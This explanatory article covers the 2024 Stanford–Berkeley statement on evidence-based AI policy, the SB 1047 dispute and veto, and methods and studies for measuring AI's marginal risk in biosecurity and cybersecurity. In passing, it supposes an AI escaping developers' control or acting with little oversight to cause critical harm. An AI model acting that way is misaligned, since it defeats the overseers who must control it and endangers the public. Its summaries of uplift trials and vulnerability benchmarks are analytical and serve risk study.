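# Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy: The Position of Stanford and Berkeley Academics

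## What dispute was the statement written for, and who wrote it?

On September 24, 2024, seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, published a short statement on artificial intelligence (AI), *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that AI policy should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks, and that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for those risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

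The authors did not define "highly committal", which most naturally means policy that binds strongly or that later governments would find hard to undo. An evidentiary standard is how strong evidence must be to justify a given action. Criminal courts, for example, require stronger evidence than civil courts.

Evidence-based policy is policy that officials choose and revise using systematic research. The idea comes from medicine. In the early 1990s, Gordon Guyatt and other physicians at McMaster University in Canada promoted "evidence-based medicine", in which doctors choose treatments based on systematic research, above all randomized trials, and rely less on custom and intuition. Governments adopted the idea later in the decade, most prominently Tony Blair's in Britain. In the United States, Donald Trump signed the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act in 2019, which requires federal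 agencies to plan how they will gather evidence. What counts as evidence varies by field. Health officials look mainly to trials and observational data, while economic officials also use theory and forecasts.

### California's SB 1047

The statement was written for the dispute over SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Wiener wanted to reduce the catastrophic risk from such models, meaning the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI. Other states had mostly legislated against harmful outputs such as misinformation and discrimination. Kohler (2024) pointed out in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that the California bill dealt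 mainly with how developers build their models.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, said in June 2024 that no existing system would qualify, as Pillay and Booth (2024) reported in *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill*. The bill was therefore written for models that nobody had yet built, which largely explains why the two sides argued so much about evidence.

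The bill's central term, "critical harm", meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person, as well as other comparably serious harms. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. That exclusion is a rough version of the test the seventeen academics would recommend, which is based on how much risk AI adds to what people can already do.

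Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The public would get a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could demand the full version. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

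Developers would also have duties after releasing a model. From 2026, an independent auditor would check their compliance every year. They would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

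The attorney general would enforce the bill. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million, plus any damages. Earlier drafts also let the state sue over negligent safety practices before any harm was imminent. Wiener narrowed this power at the request of Anthropic, a frontier developer, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) called the change the most significant amendment. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and dropped the threat of perjury charges.

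### The arguments for and against

On August 7 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in a letter that Pillay and Booth obtained. They wrote that the risks from the next generation of AI systems were probable enough to justify safety tests and precautions. They also noted that the bill set up no licensing regime and that the large developers had already promised many of the same measures voluntarily. In a separate article for *Fortune*, Bengio (2024) wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that Congress was too gridlocked to act. He was especially concerned about open models, whose weights anyone can download, because developers cannot recall them after release. Anthropic gave the bill measured support and, according to Kohler, thought serious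 misuse might become possible within one to three years.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, publicly opposed the bill on August 6, seven weeks before she signed the academics' statement. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024), she objected that the original developer would be liable for other people's misuse of a model, and argued that no developer can predict every use. She also expected the shutdown requirement to scare programmers away from open models, which university research depends on, and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

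Some of this criticism misdescribed the bill. Academics and start-ups spent far less than $100 million on a model, as Brookings noted, so the bill put no duties on them. Li's objection to the shutdown requirement was better founded. A June amendment had limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but the wording stayed ambiguous until Wiener clarified it in August, after her article.

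Large developers such as Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. The California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and "untenable liability risks".

The objection closest to the academics' statement came from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee. In a letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy. The bill tied liability to judgments about whether a system was capable of critical harm, she argued, but developers had no standardized test to confirm this. She found little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties or weapons, and ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She concluded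 that much of the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis". To support her point about the lack of evidence, she cited a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, including Bommasani and several others who later co-wrote the statement.

Her point about tests was strong, and the best reply is that the bill left the choice of methods to developers for that reason. Her point about casualties was weaker. Existing models had not killed people on a large scale, but this was thin evidence about the models the bill covered, which were all larger and did not yet exist.

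### The statement, the veto and the study

The State Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9, according to Maria Bustamante, who covered it for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom then had until the end of September to decide.

Bommasani and colleagues published the statement while SB 1047 was awaiting Governor Newsom's signature, but they took no explicit position on the bill. They cited the debate over it as proof that researchers and policy experts lacked an agreed evidence base. People disagreed about which risks mattered most, whether and when those risks would materialize, and who should deal with them. The academics placed themselves between advocates of strong regulation against extreme risks and opponents of any regulation. But they also warned that significant legislation without a clear understanding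 of the risks might do more harm than good. Given the timing, most readers probably took this warning as a comment on SB 1047.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain the phrase, which presumably means a study of how fast AI is advancing and toward what. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd"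 and said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while he could still change the text.

The same day, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the California Governor's Office named three people to help lead the analysis: Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's college of computing. Neither Cuéllar nor Chayes had signed the academics' statement. The group published its final report in June 2025.

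This order of events does not show that the statement influenced the veto. Newsom did not mention it in his veto message, and he had been talking in similar terms before it appeared. Bloomberg reported in *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) that on September 17 he voiced concern about a "chilling effect" on AI development and said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical. Lofgren had drawn the same contrast in August. Newsom was also hearing from many people that month. He remarked that a bill like this one can depend on "who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), but that is not evidence that any particular person influenced him. Li did have access to the governor, since her Stanford institute had worked with his administration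 since 2023, but this does not show that the statement changed his mind.

### The seventeen authors

Eight of the seventeen worked at Stanford or Berkeley. Most were computer scientists, and some also had ties to AI companies.

| Institution in 2024 | Authors and fields |
|---|---|
| Stanford University | Rishi Bommasani (AI models and their governance), Daniel E. Ho (law), Dan Jurafsky (linguistics and language processing), Sanmi Koyejo (machine learning), Fei-Fei Li (computer vision), Percy Liang (language models) |
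| University of California, Berkeley | Dawn Song (computer security), Ion Stoica (computer systems) |
| Princeton University | Sanjeev Arora (theory of computation and machine learning), Arvind Narayanan (technology and society) |
| University of Washington | Yejin Choi (language processing) |
| Harvard University | Hima Lakkaraju (explainable machine learning) |
| Institute for Advanced Study | Alondra Nelson (sociology of science and technology) |
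| Cornell University | Emma Pierson (machine learning, health and inequality) |
| McGill University | Joelle Pineau (machine learning) |
| INRIA, France's national computer science institute | Gaël Varoquaux (machine learning and health data) |
| Brown University | Suresh Venkatasubramanian (algorithmic fairness) |

The academics who wrote the statement held different views of AI's dangers. In 2023 Song had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047. Cuéllar, one of the three people Newsom chose to lead his study, also signed the 2023 statement. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Nelson and Venkatasubramanian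 had worked in the Biden White House on a blueprint for an AI bill of rights, which dealt largely with harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy.

People who disagreed this much could sign the same text because it proposed a way to find out how large the risks are without committing any of them to an estimate. By signing, they also expressed the hope that experts who disagree about the future might still agree in advance on what to do if a given danger appears.

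## What does the statement ask policymakers to do?

Most of the statement is a plan for research, in which Bommasani and colleagues listed five priorities and four milestones. Their only condition on legislation is that "highly committal policy" needs evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard". They explained almost none of this condition, so it is harder to interpret than the research plan.

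### The condition on strong laws

The statement bases the condition on a broader belief that policymakers should understand both AI's risks and how to reduce them. But the condition requires lawmakers to have strong evidence only of a danger, and no particular evidence that their law would reduce it. This was probably an oversight, since the statement calls elsewhere for research on mitigation.

A law might be "highly committal" because it carries large penalties, because later legislators would struggle to repeal it, or because it forbids developers to release certain models. The choice of reading matters a lot for SB 1047. The bill's duty to write a safety protocol was fairly light, and a later legislature could have dropped it. Its ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm was much heavier. A legislator who wanted to follow the statement's advice could not tell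 whether the high standard applied to the whole bill, to the ban alone or to neither. The best clue is that the statement also favors transparency requirements for advanced models and suggests a registry, so presumably neither counts as highly committal.

The statement also does not specify how high the standard of evidence should be. To judge the risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, a lawmaker might accept a laboratory study in which novices did better with a chatbot than without one, or might insist on evidence of a real attempt. The statement gives no example of a risk whose evidence already met the standard, although some of the harms it lists, such as scams and sexual images made without consent, were already happening in 2024.

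They also did not say who should decide whether the condition is met. This matters because, by their own account, the experts did not agree on the evidence. If the test is agreement among experts, almost any disputed risk will fail it, including the ones SB 1047 was about. If legislators decide for themselves, the condition adds little to what they already do.

"A high evidentiary standard" is vague, and nobody had the job of working out what it means. Vague standards can still be useful. "Reasonable care", the phrase in the final version of SB 1047, is also vague, but courts have defined it over many years of negligence cases.

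The statement sets no matching standard for inaction. It warns of the harm that ill-informed legislation might do, but not of the harm that might come from having no legislation. Yet a decision not to regulate can also be hard to undo, as Bengio's point about open models shows. The statement does call for early warnings to give society longer to respond, but the condition doesn't include this concern about time.

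### The five priorities

The statement's first priority was to understand AI's risks better. It called for research on discrimination, scams, misinformation, non-consensual intimate imagery, child sexual abuse material, cybersecurity, the environment, biosecurity and "extreme risks". This unranked list covers the main worries of nearly every camp in AI policy. The statement recommended that researchers study marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. It asked policymakers to fund this work in universities, civil society, government and industry. The authors expected the results to inform decisions about whether and how developers should release a model, and which uses of AI to permit. They did not rule out restrictions on release, but they wanted the research to come first.

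Their second priority, transparency, came closest to a proposal for regulation. They wrote that transparency requirements for advanced models would make risks easier to analyze, and that a registry of capable models "might improve transparency". Developers could report a model's size, a summary of its training data and methods, its test results, and incidents such as theft or the accidental release of weights. But they left most of this for further study, including how much developers should disclose and whether to disclose it to the public, trusted outsiders or the government. They also objected to the computing power thresholds that the Biden administration's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act used to decide which models to cover, because they saw "no solid evidence behind these numbers".

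Song, one of the statement's two lead authors, took a firmer position a month later in her talk *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*. She said that many developers published information voluntarily but that this was "not sufficient", and she wanted regulation to standardize their reports. Readers of the written statement could easily miss that she supported such a legal duty.

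The third priority is broader in the full text than in the summary at the top of the statement. In the summary, the authors asked for tools to monitor harm after developers release a model. In the full text, they asked for an "early warning detection mechanism" that also includes tests before release. In the laboratory, testers would look for dangerous capabilities and do red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. They would check above all whether the model added to the risk of cyberattacks or of biological and chemical weapons. After release, a system of adverse event reports, much like the one drug regulators use for side effects, would record how people had misused the model and what followed. The authors did not specify who should receive the warnings.

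In this passage they also made their clearest forecast. Current models might not have devastating consequences, they wrote, but much more powerful and dangerous ones would probably appear "in the near future". They wanted the warning system "as soon as possible", so that society could respond before AI crossed "predefined red lines". They clearly took catastrophic risk seriously, but their forecast is hard to reconcile with their condition on strong laws. If much riskier models are coming soon, the evidence may reach a high standard only shortly before the danger arrives, or after it. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, similarly argued that lawmakers may be too late if they wait for a warning sign and then need another 24 months to legislate. The statement does not discuss how long a government would need to act on a warning.

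The fourth priority was mitigation and defense. The authors called for research into new ways of building AI that would give greater assurance of safety, rather than relying only on current methods of alignment, meaning ways of making a model behave as its developers intend. They admitted that this research might take a long time, and in the meantime they wanted what they called "immune systems in society". Their example was better computer security, which helps against attackers whether or not they use AI, so it is an attractive investment even for someone who doubts that AI adds much risk.

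Finally, they wanted to reduce fragmentation among AI researchers through joint research projects, respectful debate "in a trusted setting" and research groups that would include social scientists, lawyers, officials and people from industry. They presented the evidence-based approach as a third position between strong regulation and none. This division is slightly odd, because how much to regulate and how to decide are separate questions, and someone who looks hard at the evidence might end up favoring strong regulation.

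The five priorities leave much more work for researchers than for lawmakers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) noted that the statement called for a registry, testing, incident reports and monitoring without giving regulators a specific role in any of them. That is mostly right, since apart from funding research, the statement asked governments for very little that an official could have started immediately.

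### The milestones and the blueprint

The statement ends with a call to action. The authors proposed a series of meetings for people from different disciplines, institutions and sides of the debate, which would work toward four milestones:

1. A taxonomy, or systematic classification, of the ways in which AI could cause harm.
2. Research on the marginal risk of AI for each of them.
3. A taxonomy of possible policies.
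4. A blueprint that recommends policy responses to different conditions in society.

The blueprint, the statement's most original idea, would pair possible future conditions with "candidate policy responses". A condition could be a harm that had already happened or a specific capability of a model. The statement gives no examples, but if tests showed that a model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software with little human help, the blueprint might recommend that developers restrict access to the model until software makers had fixed the flaws. Experts could agree on this response in advance even if they disagreed about when, or whether, the capability would appear. Transformer noted that the blueprint resembles if-then commitments, which fix in advance how a developer or government will respond to a stated capability or harm.

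The blueprint also softens the demand for strong evidence. If a capability measured in a laboratory can justify a response, governments need not wait for anyone to get hurt, and it would be unfair to accuse the academics of asking them to. But this argument only works if somebody writes the blueprint and includes specific conditions. Transformer argued that people who are serious about evidence-based regulation should offer concrete triggers for action, and was suspicious of anyone who used the phrase but refused to offer them. Bommasani and colleagues named no triggers in the statement.

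### Are the milestones too vague?

Casper and colleagues called the milestones "extremely easy to agree with" but "unworkably vague", because nobody could tell when the AI community had reached one. Their main example was the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues had already published when the statement came out. It combines a review of earlier classifications of AI risk, a taxonomy and a database that its makers keep up to date. Casper and colleagues wrote that if this was not a workable taxonomy of risks, it was unclear what would be.

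Casper and colleagues had similar doubts about the other three milestones. Researchers had already studied AI's marginal risk in particular fields, and any forecast of future marginal risk would remain partly speculative. When governments regulate, they roughly list possible policies and match them to circumstances, so work on both was arguably already under way. Casper and colleagues welcomed the milestones as an encouraging call to improve understanding, but worried that others could use arguments like these to "muddy the waters" and delay regulation.

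One could reply that the authors wanted agreement as well as documents. They planned to reach the milestones through meetings of people who disagreed, and a taxonomy by a single research team, however good, does not show that those people accept it. This defense is reasonable, but if agreement is part of the test, the authors needed to say whose agreement they wanted and how they would measure it, and they did neither.

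If existing work already met some of the milestones, the statement gave lawmakers less reason to wait. The text supports both this conclusion and the opposite one. A supporter of regulation can cite the AI Risk Repository as proof that the taxonomy exists, and an opponent can reply that the taxonomy isn't comprehensive enough. Neither can show that the other is wrong, because the statement doesn't give a date, a responsible person or a description of the finished product.

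In her talk, Song described another problem with research on marginal risk. The results change as models become more capable, so researchers have to keep repeating the analysis. That is sensible as science, but it means the research will never be finished, and requiring its completion before the blueprint begins would delay the blueprint indefinitely.

Of the four milestones, the blueprint is the least open to this objection. People might argue about its quality, but they could easily tell whether someone had published a document that listed conditions and the response to each.

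### What became of the plan

Neither the blueprint nor any record of the promised meetings appears to have been published by December 2026.

The authors promoted the plan at first. Song gave her talk at a workshop in Santa Cruz, California, on October 24 and 25, 2024, which brought together 160 researchers and others, according to FAR.AI's *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). She invited the audience to a 45-minute discussion of the proposal that afternoon. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, had organized the workshop for its own purposes, and the program also included a conversation about the failure of SB 1047. Funcheap's *AI Governance Workshop* (2026) lists a much later event with similar aims, a half-day meeting at Berkeley on April 30, 2026, about rules that are "both evidence-based and adaptive". Venkatasubramanian, one of the seventeen authors, is listed as a keynote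 speaker, but two other institutes organized the meeting, and the listing does not mention the statement.

The research on marginal risk went better, at least for cybersecurity. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), which Song co-wrote, classified the marginal risks that frontier AI creates in that field and analyzed its current and future effects. The paper recommended more detailed risk tests, AI agents for defenders, and more testing and transparency before release, all of which fit the statement's priorities. But cybersecurity is only one of the nine risks that the seventeen academics named.

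The best evidence about the meetings comes from the statement's other lead author. About a year after the statement appeared, Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, divided the work of informing policy into producing evidence, synthesizing it and forming a consensus. He wrote that many researchers and companies produced evidence, and that the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led and 96 experts wrote, synthesized it. But he found "a complete void" in consensus formation and knew of no established process for it anywhere. The seventeen academics may have met again, but if their meetings had become the lasting forum they described, he would surely have mentioned it.

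He proposed to fill the gap through NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He suggested a permanent working group, a special track for papers that try to build consensus, and debates with audience surveys before and after. These proposals are more specific than the original call for "a series of convenings" because they name an institution and the steps it should try first.

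Bommasani also gave two examples of how little researchers had settled. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but researchers had not agreed on which evaluations qualified. They were also still divided over computing-power thresholds, which the seventeen academics had criticized in 2024. Some defended the thresholds if regulators used them carefully, some rejected them as poor measures of risk, and others wanted to combine them with better measures.

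He took the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, as his model but acknowledged a weakness in it. Scientists agree most easily on expected outcomes, so a report that aims at consensus may play down extreme possibilities. He added that AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants consensus before strong policy, because experts would reach consensus last on the risks that could do the most damage. The blueprint was supposed to avoid this problem, because experts can agree on how to respond to a danger without agreeing on how likely it is. In a July 2025 article in *Science*, however, most of the same authors left it to future work to match evidence with policy responses.

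### "Science, not science fiction"

Five of the seventeen authors belonged to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and similar ideas appear in some of the institute's other writing. Stanford HAI's essay *We Need a National Vision for AI* said that there was plenty to worry about in AI but that "the Terminator isn't one of them". Its larger complaint was that the United States was unprepared for AI's benefits as well as its risks. In a December 2024 briefing to the United Nations Security Council, Li, the institute's co-director, similarly urged governments to treat AI as "a strategic asset to invest in" and not only as something to regulate.

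Fei-Fei Li gave the view its best-known form in a February 2025 article for the *Financial Times*, published just before an international AI summit in Paris. She later summarized it in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025): "we should lead with science, not science fiction." A TechCrunch report, also available as Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’*, describes the article's three principles. Li argued that policymakers should deal with AI as it is now, not with visions of the future, "whether utopia or apocalypse". They should be pragmatic, by which she meant avoiding unintended consequences and encouraging innovation. They should also support the whole AI ecosystem, including universities and open-source developers, because limits on access to models would slow research.

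Li's principles are more dismissive of extreme risk than the statement she had signed less than five months earlier. She and her co-authors had listed extreme risks for study and expected much riskier models soon. In the article, she told policymakers to avoid "the distraction of far-fetched scenarios", arguing that chatbots "are not forms of intelligence with intentions, free will or consciousness". Even if that is true, a model doesn't need consciousness to help someone attack a power grid, and the kind of research the statement recommended is needed to determine whether future models will be able to do so. Calling a scenario far-fetched before that research is done is also a prediction, and Li did not hold it to a high standard of evidence.

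Li's article also went further in supporting open models. The seventeen academics had hoped that risk analysis would help decide whether and how to release a model, while Li wanted policymakers to protect open access from the start. But her three principles offer less guidance for decisions than the statement does. They include no program of tests, no early warning system and no plan for what to do if a danger turns out to be real.

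Rob Reich, a senior fellow at the institute, agreed in the same Stanford HAI interview that AI consciousness was science fiction, but said that dismissing safety concerns to speed up development "betrays a dangerous myopia". Li herself soon put her name to a more cautious view. In March 2025 the working group she led with Chayes and Cuéllar for Governor Newsom published a draft report that urged lawmakers to anticipate risks nobody had yet thought of, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations...* (2025). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), counted predictions, models and simulations as evidence alongside harms already observed.

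## How is the marginal risk of AI measured?

To measure marginal risk, researchers have to compare the risk of a harm when people can use a given AI model with the risk of the same harm when they have only the alternatives. For example, a chatbot that explains how a virus spreads adds almost no marginal risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well.

The best-known method for this comparison comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Foundation models are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many uses, and the paper examines how much open ones add to the risk of deliberate misuse. A footnote excludes scenarios in which AI takes over. The academics' statement asked for the marginal risk of every kind of harm, so it applied the method beyond its original purpose. The method fits some extreme risks badly. No older tool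 poses the same danger as a model that might escape its developers' control, so nearly all of that risk is marginal and the comparison adds little.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six steps from threat modeling, which computer security experts use to work out who might attack a system and how. One of their examples was automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find exploitable flaws in other software.

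1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or governments.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it misbehaves, and free kits for testing break-ins. They also had a natural advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to worry about all of them.
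3. Describe the existing defenses. Software makers could run the same tools on their own code first, protect their systems in several layers and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer. ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both spotted the same flaw in a piece of code, and a company that monitors its users cannot easily tell an attacker's request from a defender's.
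5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

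They concluded that the marginal risk was low. This was reasonable in February 2024, but it depended heavily on the assumptions in the last step, and models have since become far better at finding flaws. There is some evidence that defenders can stay ahead of attackers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that large US firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws, with no sign that attackers exploited the additional ones. But those firms had a head start because Anthropic restricted access to the model, which a developer cannot do after publishing the weights.

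The same six steps led to the opposite conclusion for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use it without much skill. Many of these models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. There were already victims, and Kapoor and colleagues judged that the marginal risk was considerable and that defending against it would be hard.

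They also graded seven earlier studies of misuse, and only one, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, fully covered all six steps. A study of whether open models would give people access to pandemic viruses, for example, did not compare the models with what was already on the internet. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. But it also does not show that the risk is small. When Lofgren cited this paper against SB 1047, she could fairly use it to show that evidence was missing, but not that there was no danger.

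The authors also acknowledged that their method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to carry out the fourth step is an uplift study, which compares people who have AI with people who do not. Most early uplift studies on biological weapons were small or involved only planning. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, which found no significant uplift, and an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants.

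Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI.

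The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

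Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three middle tasks as their main measure of success. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three. The table gives the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so a ratio above 1 means the AI group succeeded more often. The 95 percent interval shows roughly which ratios are compatible with the data. The P-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to AI if AI made no difference.

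| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three middle tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.290 |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success rates was significant (79.7 against 62.5 percent). But the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one positive result is fairly weak evidence.

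Hong and colleagues also found hints of a broader benefit. They divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. After seeing how few people had finished, they designed an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

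### What the trial does and does not exclude

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but it doesn't show that there is none. The interval for the main outcome is so wide that AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

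The trial is more informative about the absolute difference. The interval runs from 9.9 percentage points in favor of the internet group to 6.9 in favor of the AI group, which excludes the gain of about 22 points the researchers had planned for. The trial is therefore quite good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks.

The study is much weaker evidence about newer models. Participants struggled with cloning partly because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues noted that specialized biology tools had since reduced such errors. They also warned against using their results to estimate the worst case.

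Users more skilled with AI might also get more from the same models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. But those who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so practice alone may not help much. The trial also excluded people with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so we can learn little from it about what AI would do for a trained biologist.

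In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. Even with a precise estimate of uplift, estimating marginal risk requires knowing how many people would try, how often existing defenses would stop them and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. For example, a 1.4-fold increase in success could matter a great deal if a successful attack would cause a pandemic.

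Researchers have measured larger effects on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outperformed experts with only the internet on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that a lack of manual skill was a large part of what held novices back there. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so uplift could grow as people learn to use them, even if the models don't improve.

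### Studies of cybersecurity

Dawn Song's group has done much of the later work on marginal risk in cybersecurity. Guo and colleagues divided a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information about the victim to stealing data or causing damage. For each stage, they assessed whether AI had shown no effect, worked only in research, appeared in some real attacks, or was already in large-scale use. In 2025 they found that AI-driven attacks on computer systems were mostly confined to research, but criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, for example through phishing and deepfakes. They expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

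This scale shows how widely attackers use AI, but not how much additional damage they do with it. Some of the paper's figures have the same problem. For example, it cites a 260 percent rise in voice phishing from 2022 to 2023, but a comparison of two years cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes.

The group has also built tests of what AI can do. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real software, given a description of each flaw and the code. It includes 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. Including repairs helps in judging how easy defense is.

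Neither is a study of marginal risk, because a high score does not show how much better an attacker would do with the agent than with a fuzzer and some time. But *CyberGym* did produce one piece of indirect evidence. The researchers used AI to discover 34 previously unknown flaws, which people with existing tools had apparently missed.

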